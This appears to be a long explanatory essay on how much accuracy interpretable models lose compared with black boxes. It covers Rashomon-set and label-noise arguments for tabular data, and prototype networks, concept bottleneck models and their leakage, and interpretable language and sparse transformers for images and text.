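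But this also means that much of the result depends on the closeness assumption. If every complex model has a simple neighbour that agrees with it on at least 99% of cases, then the best complex model's neighbour is at most one percentage point less accurate, whether or not any other models are good. A large Rashomon set helps when simple neighbours are further away. Suppose the assumption guarantees only 95% agreement, and the best complex model's neighbour is too inaccurate. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius 5% somewhere else, there is still a good simple model inside that ball.

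Rudin and colleagues consider the closeness assumption reasonable, since shallow trees approximate deeper ones and trees can approximate any function. This is true if the trees have enough leaves. One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list concerns functions that are constant on each of *N* pieces, as a tree is on its leaves. When such a function approximates a smooth function of *k* features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to

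$$N^{-1/k}$$

With one feature, doubling the number of pieces halves the error. With ten features, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many pieces, and the model is no longer simple. This is a worst case, and real data often need fewer pieces, but how close the approximation is should still be checked.

Another version of the argument replaces closeness with luck. If a share *r* of the complex models is good, and the simple class is a random sample of *m* of them, then the chance that it includes a good model is about

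$$1-(1-r)^m$$

For *r* = 1% and *m* = 500, the chance is 99.3%. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random. The simple models might all be clustered together, far from the good ones.

### What the theorem does not provide

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem proves that a simple model exists but gives no way to find it. "Simple" here means that the model comes from a smaller class, so a person may still be unable to follow it.

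The theorem also doesn't establish whether a particular dataset has a large enough Rashomon set. The set that matters contains the models that do well on new cases, and no one can compute it from the training data. Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence on 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, counting a tree as good if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest error among five standard methods. On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five methods, from logistic regression to random forests, performed within about five points of each other. The methods sometimes did equally well on datasets with small ratios too, so similar performance doesn't imply a large ratio.

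The ratios they called large were around 10⁻³⁹. At that rate, a random sample of 500 trees has practically no chance of including a good one. Many good trees still exist, because 20 yes-or-no features allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ trees of this depth. So luck can't explain why simple models do well on these datasets, and closeness has to explain it instead. A five-point margin is also very coarse for this purpose, because the best interpretable models usually trail black boxes by much less.

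The experiments suggest a quick test that a team can do before spending months looking for an interpretable model, which is to run several standard methods of different kinds. If the methods perform about equally well, the search is probably worthwhile, but if their performance differs widely, the theory gives no reason to expect a good simple model. Semenova and colleagues never found a large ratio on a dataset where the methods' performance clearly differed.

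### From noisy labels to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that a dataset can have many good models because its labels are noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on whether he finds a job, and a table of his past offences doesn't contain that. The paper's argument that noise leads to simple models has four steps.

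It begins with a calculation. Suppose a model is wrong about a share *e* of cases, and then each label flips at random with probability *n*. The model is now wrong when it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or when it was right before and the label flipped:

$$\text{new error} = e(1-n) + (1-e)n = n + e(1-2n)$$

If a fifth of the labels flip, a model's error rises from 10% to 26%. The measured error also varies more by chance, typically by about 3.1 points on 200 cases when the true error is 26%, compared with 2.1 points when it is 10%.

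Next, this instability makes overfitting worse. A model overfits when it learns accidents of the training cases that don't recur in new ones. For the models in the Rashomon set, Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how far the error on new cases can exceed the training error. With *N* training cases and *M* models in the set, the excess is, with probability 1 − α, at most

$$\frac{2}{3N}\log\frac{M}{\alpha} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{M}{\alpha}}$$

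Here σ² is the largest variance of the loss among those models, and a model with error *e* has variance *e*(1 − *e*). With 1,000 cases, a million models and α = 5%, raising the error from 10% to 26% raises the limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points. This is an upper limit, so actual overfitting may be much milder.

In the third step, the analyst tests models on held-out cases, sees that the complex ones overfit, and switches to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using held-out tests to choose the depth of a CART tree. The more noise they added, the shallower the chosen tree. In a similar experiment with boosted trees, the best number of trees fell as noise increased.

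Finally, the simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, meaning that good models make up a larger share of it. Adding a level to existing trees produces some good trees from the good ones but far more bad trees from the bad ones, so the share of good models shrinks as the class grows. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and they found the same pattern on all 19 datasets where they measured it, using trees on some and linear models on others. By the packing argument, a larger ratio makes it more likely that an even simpler model would also be accurate enough.

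They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. Also, the simpler models in the third step are not necessarily interpretable. For example, an analyst who responds to noise by cutting a boosted model from 500 trees to 50 has done what the path describes but still has a black box.

*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, a later paper by Boner, Chen and colleagues, lists eight recidivism and credit datasets on which a decision tree with four to ten leaves is as accurate as a black box. Anyone could memorise a tree that small, so this is better evidence than the EBM results that a truly readable model can match a black box. But a tree with five leaves can give only five different scores, so it could match a black box in accuracy and still be worse at ranking people by risk.

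### How noise hides a difference

Noise also brings simple and complex models closer together in a way that has nothing to do with overfitting. Suppose some true rule determines the labels, and a simple rule disagrees with it on a share *d* of cases. Each label then flips with probability *n*. The true rule has an accuracy of 1 − *n*. The simple rule has the same accuracy wherever the two agree, but where they disagree it is right only if the label flipped. Its accuracy is therefore

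$$(1-d)(1-n) + dn = (1-n) - d(1-2n)$$

So the measured gap between the two rules is *d*(1 − 2*n*). The table shows how it shrinks as *n* grows when the rules disagree on 5% of cases.

| Share of labels that flip | Accuracy of the true rule | Accuracy of the simple rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

The simple rule is the same in every row and disagrees with the true rule on one case in twenty. Noise makes that disagreement harder to detect but doesn't remove it. At 40% noise, the simple rule would match or beat the true rule's accuracy in about one in ten tests of 1,000 cases.

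How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks entered 40% of the labels wrongly, the simple rule really does get 5% of people wrong, and the one-point gap on the test understates that. If the noise is chance in the world, as with a borrower who may or may not lose his job, the simple rule really is only one point less accurate, because nobody could have predicted those outcomes better. The same question arises when people judge the same moral case differently.

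The formula also shows how noise enlarges the Rashomon set. With no noise, a model has to agree with the true rule on 99% of cases to come within one percentage point of its accuracy, but at 40% noise, agreeing on 95% is enough.

Real noise is rarely spread so evenly, and only the noise in cases where the two rules disagree affects the accuracy gap between them. If the rules disagree on 5% of cases and noise flips 45% of the labels in those cases, the gap is half a percentage point, even if all the other labels are correct. With no noise in those cases, the gap is five points, regardless of the noise elsewhere.

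This shrinkage can reduce a complex model's lead almost to nothing, but it can't put the simple model ahead. Overfitting, which is easy to confuse with shrinkage, can. Suppose a complex model has learned so many chance patterns in its training data that it disagrees with the true rule on 8% of cases, while the simple rule still disagrees on 5%. At 20% noise, the simple rule is 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

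More data would distinguish overfitting from label noise, because a larger training set reduces overfitting but not the rate of random flips in the labels. In the example with a million models, going from 1,000 cases to 440,000 lowers the limit on overfitting from 9.2 points to about 0.4. The heart-attack survey was about that large, so overfitting probably wasn't what limited the black boxes' accuracy there. More likely, the data contained few patterns that a simple model couldn't express, or noise shrank whatever advantage the black boxes had.

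### Noisy and non-noisy problems

In 2025, Rudin tied her claim to noisy outcomes and classed both computer vision and language as non-noisy. For example, if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. She thinks the two kinds of problem differ enough to be separate subfields of machine learning, though the subfields have no names. Neural networks dominate the non-noisy kind, and she says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't".

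The idea that noise determines whether a simple model can match a complex one fits the wing-section data, where meaningful columns were not enough for parity. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is harder to explain this way, because its labels have hardly any noise and yet almost every method does well on it. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to large margins, meaning that images of different digits lie far apart, so there are many ways to draw a boundary between them. Coupkova and Boutin's calculations support this explanation. They took two bell-shaped clouds of points and calculated the Rashomon ratio, the share of all straight-line classifiers that are nearly as good as the best. The ratio approaches 100% as the clouds move apart. It is lowest, at around 36% with one feature and 18% with two, when their centres are about two standard deviations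 apart. It rises again as the clouds merge, because then every line is about equally useless. A large Rashomon ratio can therefore mean either that a problem is very easy or that it is hopeless.

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is also fairly free of noise, but Semenova and colleagues observed in 2019 that more and more complex models kept improving on it. Noise therefore can't be what separates MNIST from ImageNet. (Parity on MNIST doesn't mean that the models are readable, either. A linear model of these images has a weight for each of 784 pixels.)

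Simple models do badly on some noisy problems. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the two switches are in different positions. A scoring system that adds points for each switch can get at most three of the four combinations right, so *d* is 25%. If 20% of the records of whether the lamp was on are wrong, the true rule scores 80% and the scoring system 65%. The noise cuts the gap from 25 points to 15, which is still large. But the true rule takes only one short sentence to state, so an analyst who allowed a two-feature term would have found an interpretable model with no gap.

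Image datasets can have noisy labels too. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, and several of the works they cite are about classifying images. But this noise doesn't make a short rule list about pixels competitive with a neural network, because the rule list makes far too many errors even without it.

Rudin and her co-authors sometimes claim more than this allows. *Amazing Things* says that knowing the data are noisy, before seeing any of them, is enough to determine whether good simple models will exist. It suggests that policymakers could use this as evidence for making interpretable models the default in many high-stakes decisions. But the gap is *d* multiplied by 1 − 2*n*, and nobody knows *d* until someone has tried to build the simple model. People have tried many times for recidivism and loans, and those results are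 a better argument for the policy than the noise is.

### Why imitating a black box is harder

A team that fits a simple model to a black box's outputs will usually see a trade-off, even on data where a simple model could predict the real labels just as well. Rudin and colleagues explain that this happens because the black box's outputs have no noise. A fixed model always gives the same answer for the same features, so the noise level *n* is zero and every disagreement between the two models counts in full.

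Suppose a black box has learned the true rule perfectly, noise has flipped 40% of the real labels, and a simple model disagrees with the black box on 5% of cases. The simple model's fidelity to the black box is 95%, five points short of perfect, but its accuracy on the real labels is only one point lower than the black box's. If the black box has overfitted, the simple model may even be more accurate, and raising its fidelity would mean copying the black box's mistakes as well.

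Overfitting can't give the simple model an advantage here either. A team can generate unlimited noise-free training data by running the black box on new cases, and with enough data a complex imitator will nearly always be more accurate than a simple one.

Low fidelity is therefore poor evidence that interpretable models are less accurate. Fidelity limits the gap in accuracy between two models, since models that agree on 95% of cases can differ by at most five percentage points, but it doesn't show which model is more accurate.

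### A proof that simple models can always be improved

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved a result in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that seems to contradict all of this. In their model, a college admits the top-ranked applicants. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. A look-up table gives the true merit of every combination of features. Group membership makes no difference to merit, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have high-merit combinations.

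A simple predictor sorts applicants into cells, each defined by fixing some features and ignoring the others. It scores everyone in a cell at the cell's average merit. Decision trees have this form, and so do models that drop some features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that for every such predictor there is a more complex one that is at least as good at every admission rate, both in the average merit of admitted students and in the share who come from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate, the more complex predictor is strictly better on both.

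Suppose the college saves time by not reading essays. Among applicants with good grades, those with strong essays have a merit of 9 and those with weak essays a merit of 5. The advantaged group has 100 applicants with good grades, of whom 60 wrote strong essays. The disadvantaged group has 50, of whom 20 wrote strong essays. Without the essays, the college can't distinguish between these 150 applicants, whose average merit is about 7.1. If it fills 20 places at random from these applicants, about a third go to the disadvantaged group.

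Now suppose the college first picks the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays. The average merit of those admitted rises to 9, and all of them come from the disadvantaged group. The proof shows that some such change is always available. The change uses group membership, which the law may forbid in some settings. If the college ranked everyone by essay instead, average merit would rise just as much, but only a quarter of the places would go to the disadvantaged group.

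The simple predictor also gives the college a new reason to discriminate. Among applicants with good grades, advantaged ones have an average merit of 7.4 and disadvantaged ones 6.6, so a college that doesn't read the essays can admit better students on average by favouring the advantaged group. Reading the essays removes this reason, because an applicant's group then tells the college nothing more about merit.

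Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem is compatible with the Rashomon results because it concerns whether any improvement exists, however small. They assume that no two combinations of features have exactly the same merit, so treating two combinations alike always loses something, even if only a millionth of a point. Semenova and colleagues ask whether a simple model comes within a margin of the best, and a loss that small is within any margin anyone would choose. An additive score such as a GAM also falls outside Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of simplicity, because it can give every combination of features a different value.

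Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume the look-up table is known. A real college would have to estimate it from past students, and 30 yes-or-no features give over a billion combinations, most of which no student has ever had. So the college may be unable to find the better predictor, even though it exists, and may overfit if it tries. They mention overfitting as a separate reason to prefer simple models.

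Their result is still a useful warning that average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose a simple rule departs from the true one on 5% of applicants, all of whom belong to a group that makes up 10% of the total. The simple rule then misjudges half of that group. If noise flips 40% of the labels, its measured accuracy is only one point lower than the true rule's.

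## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on images and language?

On images and text, a rule list or GAM that works directly on the raw data is usually far less accurate than a neural network. Researchers have therefore used a neural network to turn the image or text into a smaller set of features, and a readable final step to turn those features into an answer. The readable step typically lowers accuracy by a few percentage points at most. But the features often don't mean what their names suggest, and making sure that they do can lower accuracy much more.

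### Why rules over pixels and single words fail

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would fill a table row with 150,528 columns, three for each pixel. The column for the amount of green in a pixel near the centre may show part of a wing in one photo of a parrot and part of a leaf in another. If the photographer moves slightly to the left, nearly every value shifts to a different column, although the parrot hasn't changed. A rule such as "if column 70,000 is above 0.6, predict parrot" is therefore useless, even though it is easy to read.

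Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) explain in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that pixels and words, unlike the columns of a table, get much of their meaning from their neighbours. Swapping two columns loses no information, because age and prior offences mean the same thing in either order. Each question in a decision tree is about a single feature, which they say is why trees can't outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

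A word-count model has the same trouble with text. It has a column for each word in its vocabulary, records how often the word occurs, and adds up a weight for each occurrence. This can work for sorting news by topic, since a story that mentions goalkeepers is probably about sport. But "the court cleared the driver and blamed the cyclist" has the same word counts as "the court cleared the cyclist and blamed the driver", so the model gives them the same score. Columns for three-word phrases would separate them, but even a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows eight billion such phrases, and almost none of them occur in the training data. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so it can tell the two sentences apart.

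Rules are therefore useful only after something has learned better features. A neural network learns them layer by layer, and its later layers produce a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its learned representation. An interpretable step can take this representation as input but can't replace it. Rudin also counts vision and language as non-noisy problems, so noise does little to obscure a simple model's mistakes.

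### Prototype networks

In 2019 Rudin suggested defining interpretability for images by how experts explain their own classifications. An ornithologist points to the head or the wing and says which species it looks like. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, built a network called ProtoPNet that works in a similar way. It identifies a bird in four steps:

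1. An ordinary image network converts the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. A further layer stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A prototype is a list of the same length, taken from one cell of one training photo, such as the head of a particular clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the cell whose numbers are closest and turns the distance into a similarity score.
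4. For each species, the network multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the answer.

If *d* is the distance between the prototype and the closest cell, the similarity score is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. For one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the score was 3.954 for a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. Ignoring ε, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

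During training, the network learns to place the cells of each photo near prototypes of the right species and far from those of other species. Chen and colleagues then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of that species, so that a person can look at it. They prove that if the replacement moves the prototypes only a little, predictions that were correct and reasonably confident don't change.

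ProtoPNet's explanations give a person more information than a heat map of the image regions a network uses. Rudin shows a photo whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same. ProtoPNet also shows what it compared each region with, and those comparisons are part of its calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tested six underlying networks with and without the prototype layer. They used cropped images from CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

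| Underlying network | Accuracy without prototypes | Accuracy with prototypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest networks and lowered it for the four strongest. The most accurate network without prototypes scored 82.3%, and the most accurate one with them scored 80.2%, a loss of about two points. On photos of 196 car models, adding prototypes changed accuracy by at most three points.

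Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy on birds to 84.8%, close to the best deep networks of the time. Combining three ordinary networks would probably improve their accuracy too, so this result doesn't show that using prototypes loses no accuracy. The combined model is still a scoring sheet, but with up to 30 prototypes per species, or 6,000 in total, nobody will read all of it.

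### Does "this" look like "that" to a person?

ProtoPNet compares image patches as lists of numbers, and two patches can have similar numbers for reasons a person wouldn't guess. If it matches one reddish, round head to another, the viewer can't tell whether the colour or the shape counted. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) raised this problem in *This Looks Like Those*, which Rudin also co-wrote, and changed the design so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches are all red but have different shapes, the viewer can infer that colour matters. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of the original prototype networks.

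*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a separate method that explains what ProtoPNet's prototypes mean. This somewhat weakens the case for ProtoPNet, which was promoted as needing no separate explanation. The prediction is still the sum of similarity scores that ProtoPNet displays, but viewers can't fully follow the calculation if they need help to know what a score measures.

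The picture can also show the evidence in the wrong place. In a deep network, each cell of the grid may depend on most of the photo, so a match that appears on the bird's head may partly reflect its wings or the background. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that training methods for prototypes can encourage a cell to match its own region of the image but don't guarantee it.

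Accuracy doesn't measure whether prototypes help people. Chen and colleagues chose not to measure interpretability with a number and relied on the resemblance between the network's procedure and an expert's. In a direct test, people would see the prototypes and scores for a new photo and judge whether the network had the species right. This could be hard, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing match. The heads of two sparrow species look alike to most people, so "this looks like that" may be true even when the network has picked the wrong species.

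### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses named features instead of image patches. One part of it, *g*, turns the image into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". Another part, *f*, predicts the label from those scores alone:

$$\text{image} \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{concept scores} \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \text{label}$$

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived a design in which a model first scores concepts that people understand, such as bone spurs, and then bases its prediction on those scores. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray can set the spur's score to zero and watch the prediction change. Researchers had tried this design for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook it, which helped create the impression of a trade-off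 between accuracy and interpretability.

Koh and colleagues tested a bottleneck model on 36,369 knee x-rays. The model predicted ten clinical signs, such as joint narrowing, and used them to grade arthritis severity on a four-level scale. Its typical error was 0.418 grades, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. Radiologists use the same signs to assign the grade, so it makes sense that relying on them loses little accuracy.

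In the bird task, the concepts were 112 attributes describing colour, shape and other features. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model that learned concepts and species together misidentified 19.9%, and one that learned them separately misidentified 24.0%.

The comparison with the standard network somewhat favors the bottleneck model, because only the bottleneck model learned from the concept labels. Koh and colleagues also trained an unrestricted network to predict the concepts as a side task. Its error on birds was 16.2%, so the best bottleneck model was 3.7 points worse than this network, compared with 2.4 points worse than the standard one. On the x-rays, the unrestricted network's typical error was 0.425 grades, so the bottleneck model still lost no accuracy there.

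The x-ray model is less interpretable than it sounds, however. The bird model predicts a species from a weighted sum of the concepts, but the x-ray model uses a small three-layer neural network to turn the ten signs into a grade.

### Concept scores that contain more than their names

A bottleneck model's accuracy is evidence for interpretable models only if it comes from the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by giving several classifiers only the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each bird photo. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Bottleneck models regularly exceed 70% using scores for the same attributes, so those scores must contain information that the annotators' records don't.

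Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. A person reads both as "probably curved", but the final step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding every score to yes or no prevents this, but it doesn't solve the problem on the bird data because of how Koh and colleagues prepared the labels. The original annotations were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave every photo of that species the same attributes. A crow gets "black wing" even in a photo that shows only its head. The yes-or-no answers for a species therefore form a pattern that identifies it, and a model can get them all right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes.

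There is good evidence that models do something like this. The majority-vote labels match what annotators recorded for individual photos only about 82% of the time, so a model that described only what was visible would match the labels about that often. The models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time, which requires predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo. This reverses the supposed order of reasoning, in which the model infers the species from the attributes.

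Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photo each concept score could depend on, and measured how well a weighted sum of the scores could identify the species:

| What each concept score can depend on | Agreement with the concept labels | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photo | 95.8% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| One patch of 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
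| One patch of 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores identify species about as well as the human annotations do. But small patches don't ensure that the model uses the right part of the image. When trained on the majority-vote labels, it put its strongest evidence near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, apparently because it was recognising the species from the head and inferring the body concepts from the species. Training on the annotations of individual photos narrowed the gap, to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

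The audit also blurred the relevant part of the bird, such as the wing when the concept was wing colour. In the 33-pixel model, this lowered the concept score by 0.437 on average, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes a list of numbers for each concept to the final step, it lowered the displayed score by only 0.034, compared with 0.017 for a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed this model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the score a person would inspect changed little.

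Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, the final step has learned to use it as evidence of species. An ornithologist who corrects the score after looking at the beak then gives that step a number that describes only the beak. Corrections can still work, since Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts at test time greatly improved accuracy. The audit tested only whether the scores respond to the right evidence and didn't test corrections directly.

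Accuracy from the named attributes could exceed 37.5%, because one online worker annotated each photo, sometimes wrongly, and a careful ornithologist's notes would probably identify more birds. A score can also legitimately record how curved a beak is, which a yes-or-no answer can't. Saralajew and colleagues also accept Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. So not all of the difference between 37.5% and 70% is cheating, though 70% still isn't the accuracy of reasoning from the 112 named attributes.

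### Random strings as concepts

Newer bottleneck models don't need people to annotate images. A language model suggests the concepts, and a vision–language model, which has learned from images with text, scores how well each concept fits each image. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in one common design with terms from Roman law or random strings of letters. The model still worked with both, and with the random strings it classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes.

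This happens because both parts of the design are linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums. Suppose the underlying network represents an image by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and only *a* matters for the label. The concept layer computes "stripes" as *a* + *b* and "fur" as *a* − *b*. The final step can recover *a* exactly:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{stripes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{fur}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b) = a$$

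Calling the two scores "hboxpfschan" and "yeoxs" would change nothing. With enough concepts, the final step can undo whatever the concept layer did.

Tapli and colleagues repaired the design by putting a non-linear step in the concept layer, which the final step can't simply undo. Replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. The repair is only partial, because the model was still right about 60% of the time with irrelevant concepts, while guessing would be right 1% of the time.

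The repaired model, with sensible concepts, also scored lower on ImageNet100, at 82.3% compared with 91.3% for an unrestricted model that used a weighted sum of the same network's representation without any concepts. Training the repaired model to imitate the unrestricted one raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On Places365, which has photographs of 365 kinds of scene, it reached 35.4% with the same training, compared with 47.3% for the unrestricted model. Using named concepts therefore still lowered accuracy by about 6 points on ImageNet100 and 12 on Places365.

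The gap on ImageNet100 fell to 1.2 points with a different vision–language model and to 0.4 with Perception Encoder, a newer image network. Better concept scores or leakage could explain the smaller gaps. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test models trained by imitation for leakage.

Their model also identifies 86.7% of the CUB birds, more than the 2018 prototype networks did. But they used an image network already fine-tuned on those birds, so that network may have supplied information about the species as well as the concepts.

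### Small sets of discovered concepts

One can also look for concepts inside the network instead of choosing them in advance. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a representation using a few active features out of many thousands. They trained a small black box on the same representation, then added features to a readable model one at a time, each time choosing the feature that best explained the remaining differences between the two models. On a set of ten everyday classes, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the readable model recognise chainsaws.

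Across six image datasets, the final models used an average of 145 features and were 0.4 points less accurate than the black box. They beat it on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower and came within two points on ten dog breeds and on a medical dataset with seven types of skin lesion. On the lesions, the hardest case, the model needed 135 features to reach even 90% of its full accuracy. The black box was itself weak there, so coming close to it is less impressive.

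For a single image, the model can stop adding features once it is confident. It identified a gorilla from two features but needed 14 to reach 95% confidence on a polar bear. A person could check two features easily and 14 with some patience.

These features start without names. Stammer and colleagues use an automated system that edits images to test what a feature responds to. They recommend that a person check the names, and call verifying them an open problem. They also choose features by how well they match the black box, so if the black box recognises a disease from the ruler that dermatologists place beside a lesion, the readable model may do the same. The readable model has only a few dozen features, which makes this easier to notice.

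### Interpretable language models

Stammer and colleagues used the same method on text. They sorted news stories by topic with 90.4% accuracy using about 94 features, and identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts with 76.0% accuracy using 100. Both results were within 0.2 points of a black box using the same representation. To test the features' names, one language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new texts. Predicted and actual responses had a correlation of 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions were informative but far from complete.

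Choosing one of a few labels is much easier than writing text, where a model has to choose each word from a vocabulary of thousands. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the model. They first collected more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label text with them, covering over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then placed a concept layer between the transformer and the step that chooses the output. The score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions, so one can see how much each concept raised or lowered it. Some contributions come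 from unlabelled concepts or a remainder, because the named concepts don't cover everything in ordinary text.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computation by a factor of a thousand. They found a small loss in performance that stayed fixed as scale increased, and more of each prediction went through the concepts in larger models. The company is reporting on its own product, but this paired comparison is the right way to measure the loss.

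The extra size also matters less in large models. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. In the 2026 experiments with tiny language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Steerling's design increased the parameter count by 44%, from 4.21 million for an ordinary model to 6.07 million.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether people can use a readable concept layer to correct a model's mistakes. It replaced concept values that Steerling-8B had predicted with chosen ones, and also ran experiments on an ordinary language model. It concluded that such methods cannot correct language models' errors, even when the models represent the relevant information almost perfectly. Evidently, people can read a concept's contribution without knowing which concept to change.

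### Making the whole network readable

All of these models leave the transformer itself opaque. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the inside readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights (the numbers that connect one part of the network to another) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need, which left a small circuit.

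One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections, and a person can follow every step. An early layer computes one number that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that shows whether it is single or double. A later layer uses the first number to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the output.

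Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of another circuit by using it to predict a new error, which is better evidence of understanding than finding an explanation plausible. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability.

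On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar performance. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, even though the circuits performed tasks that are easy for a beginning programmer.

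Later work has made some progress. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. However, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so understanding each weight is not enough to understand the model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds readable features into a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and reports a "modest interpretability tax", so a performance gap remains.

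### Where the accuracy is lost

The final decision step accounts for very little of the gap. The unrestricted model that scored 91.3% on ImageNet100 used a weighted sum of the representation, which is about as simple as a final step can be. The same kind of weighted sum scored 96.6% with the representation from Perception Encoder, so the improvement came entirely from better features. Stammer and colleagues kept the representation fixed and found that a readable final step lowered accuracy on images by an average of 0.4 points.

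Most of the loss comes from restricting the representation. In Tapli and colleagues' experiments, requiring features to match named concepts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 12 points, depending on the dataset and the networks. Requiring each concept score to come from a small patch lowered accuracy on the bird data by 29 points, though the switch may have changed more than the network's field of view. Gao and colleagues tried to make the whole representation readable, which multiplied the computation by at least a hundred.

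Rudin's 2019 claim that image networks can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy is true if the interpretable part is a readable final step. The claim does not extend to the part of the network that turns pixels into features, which does most of the computation.

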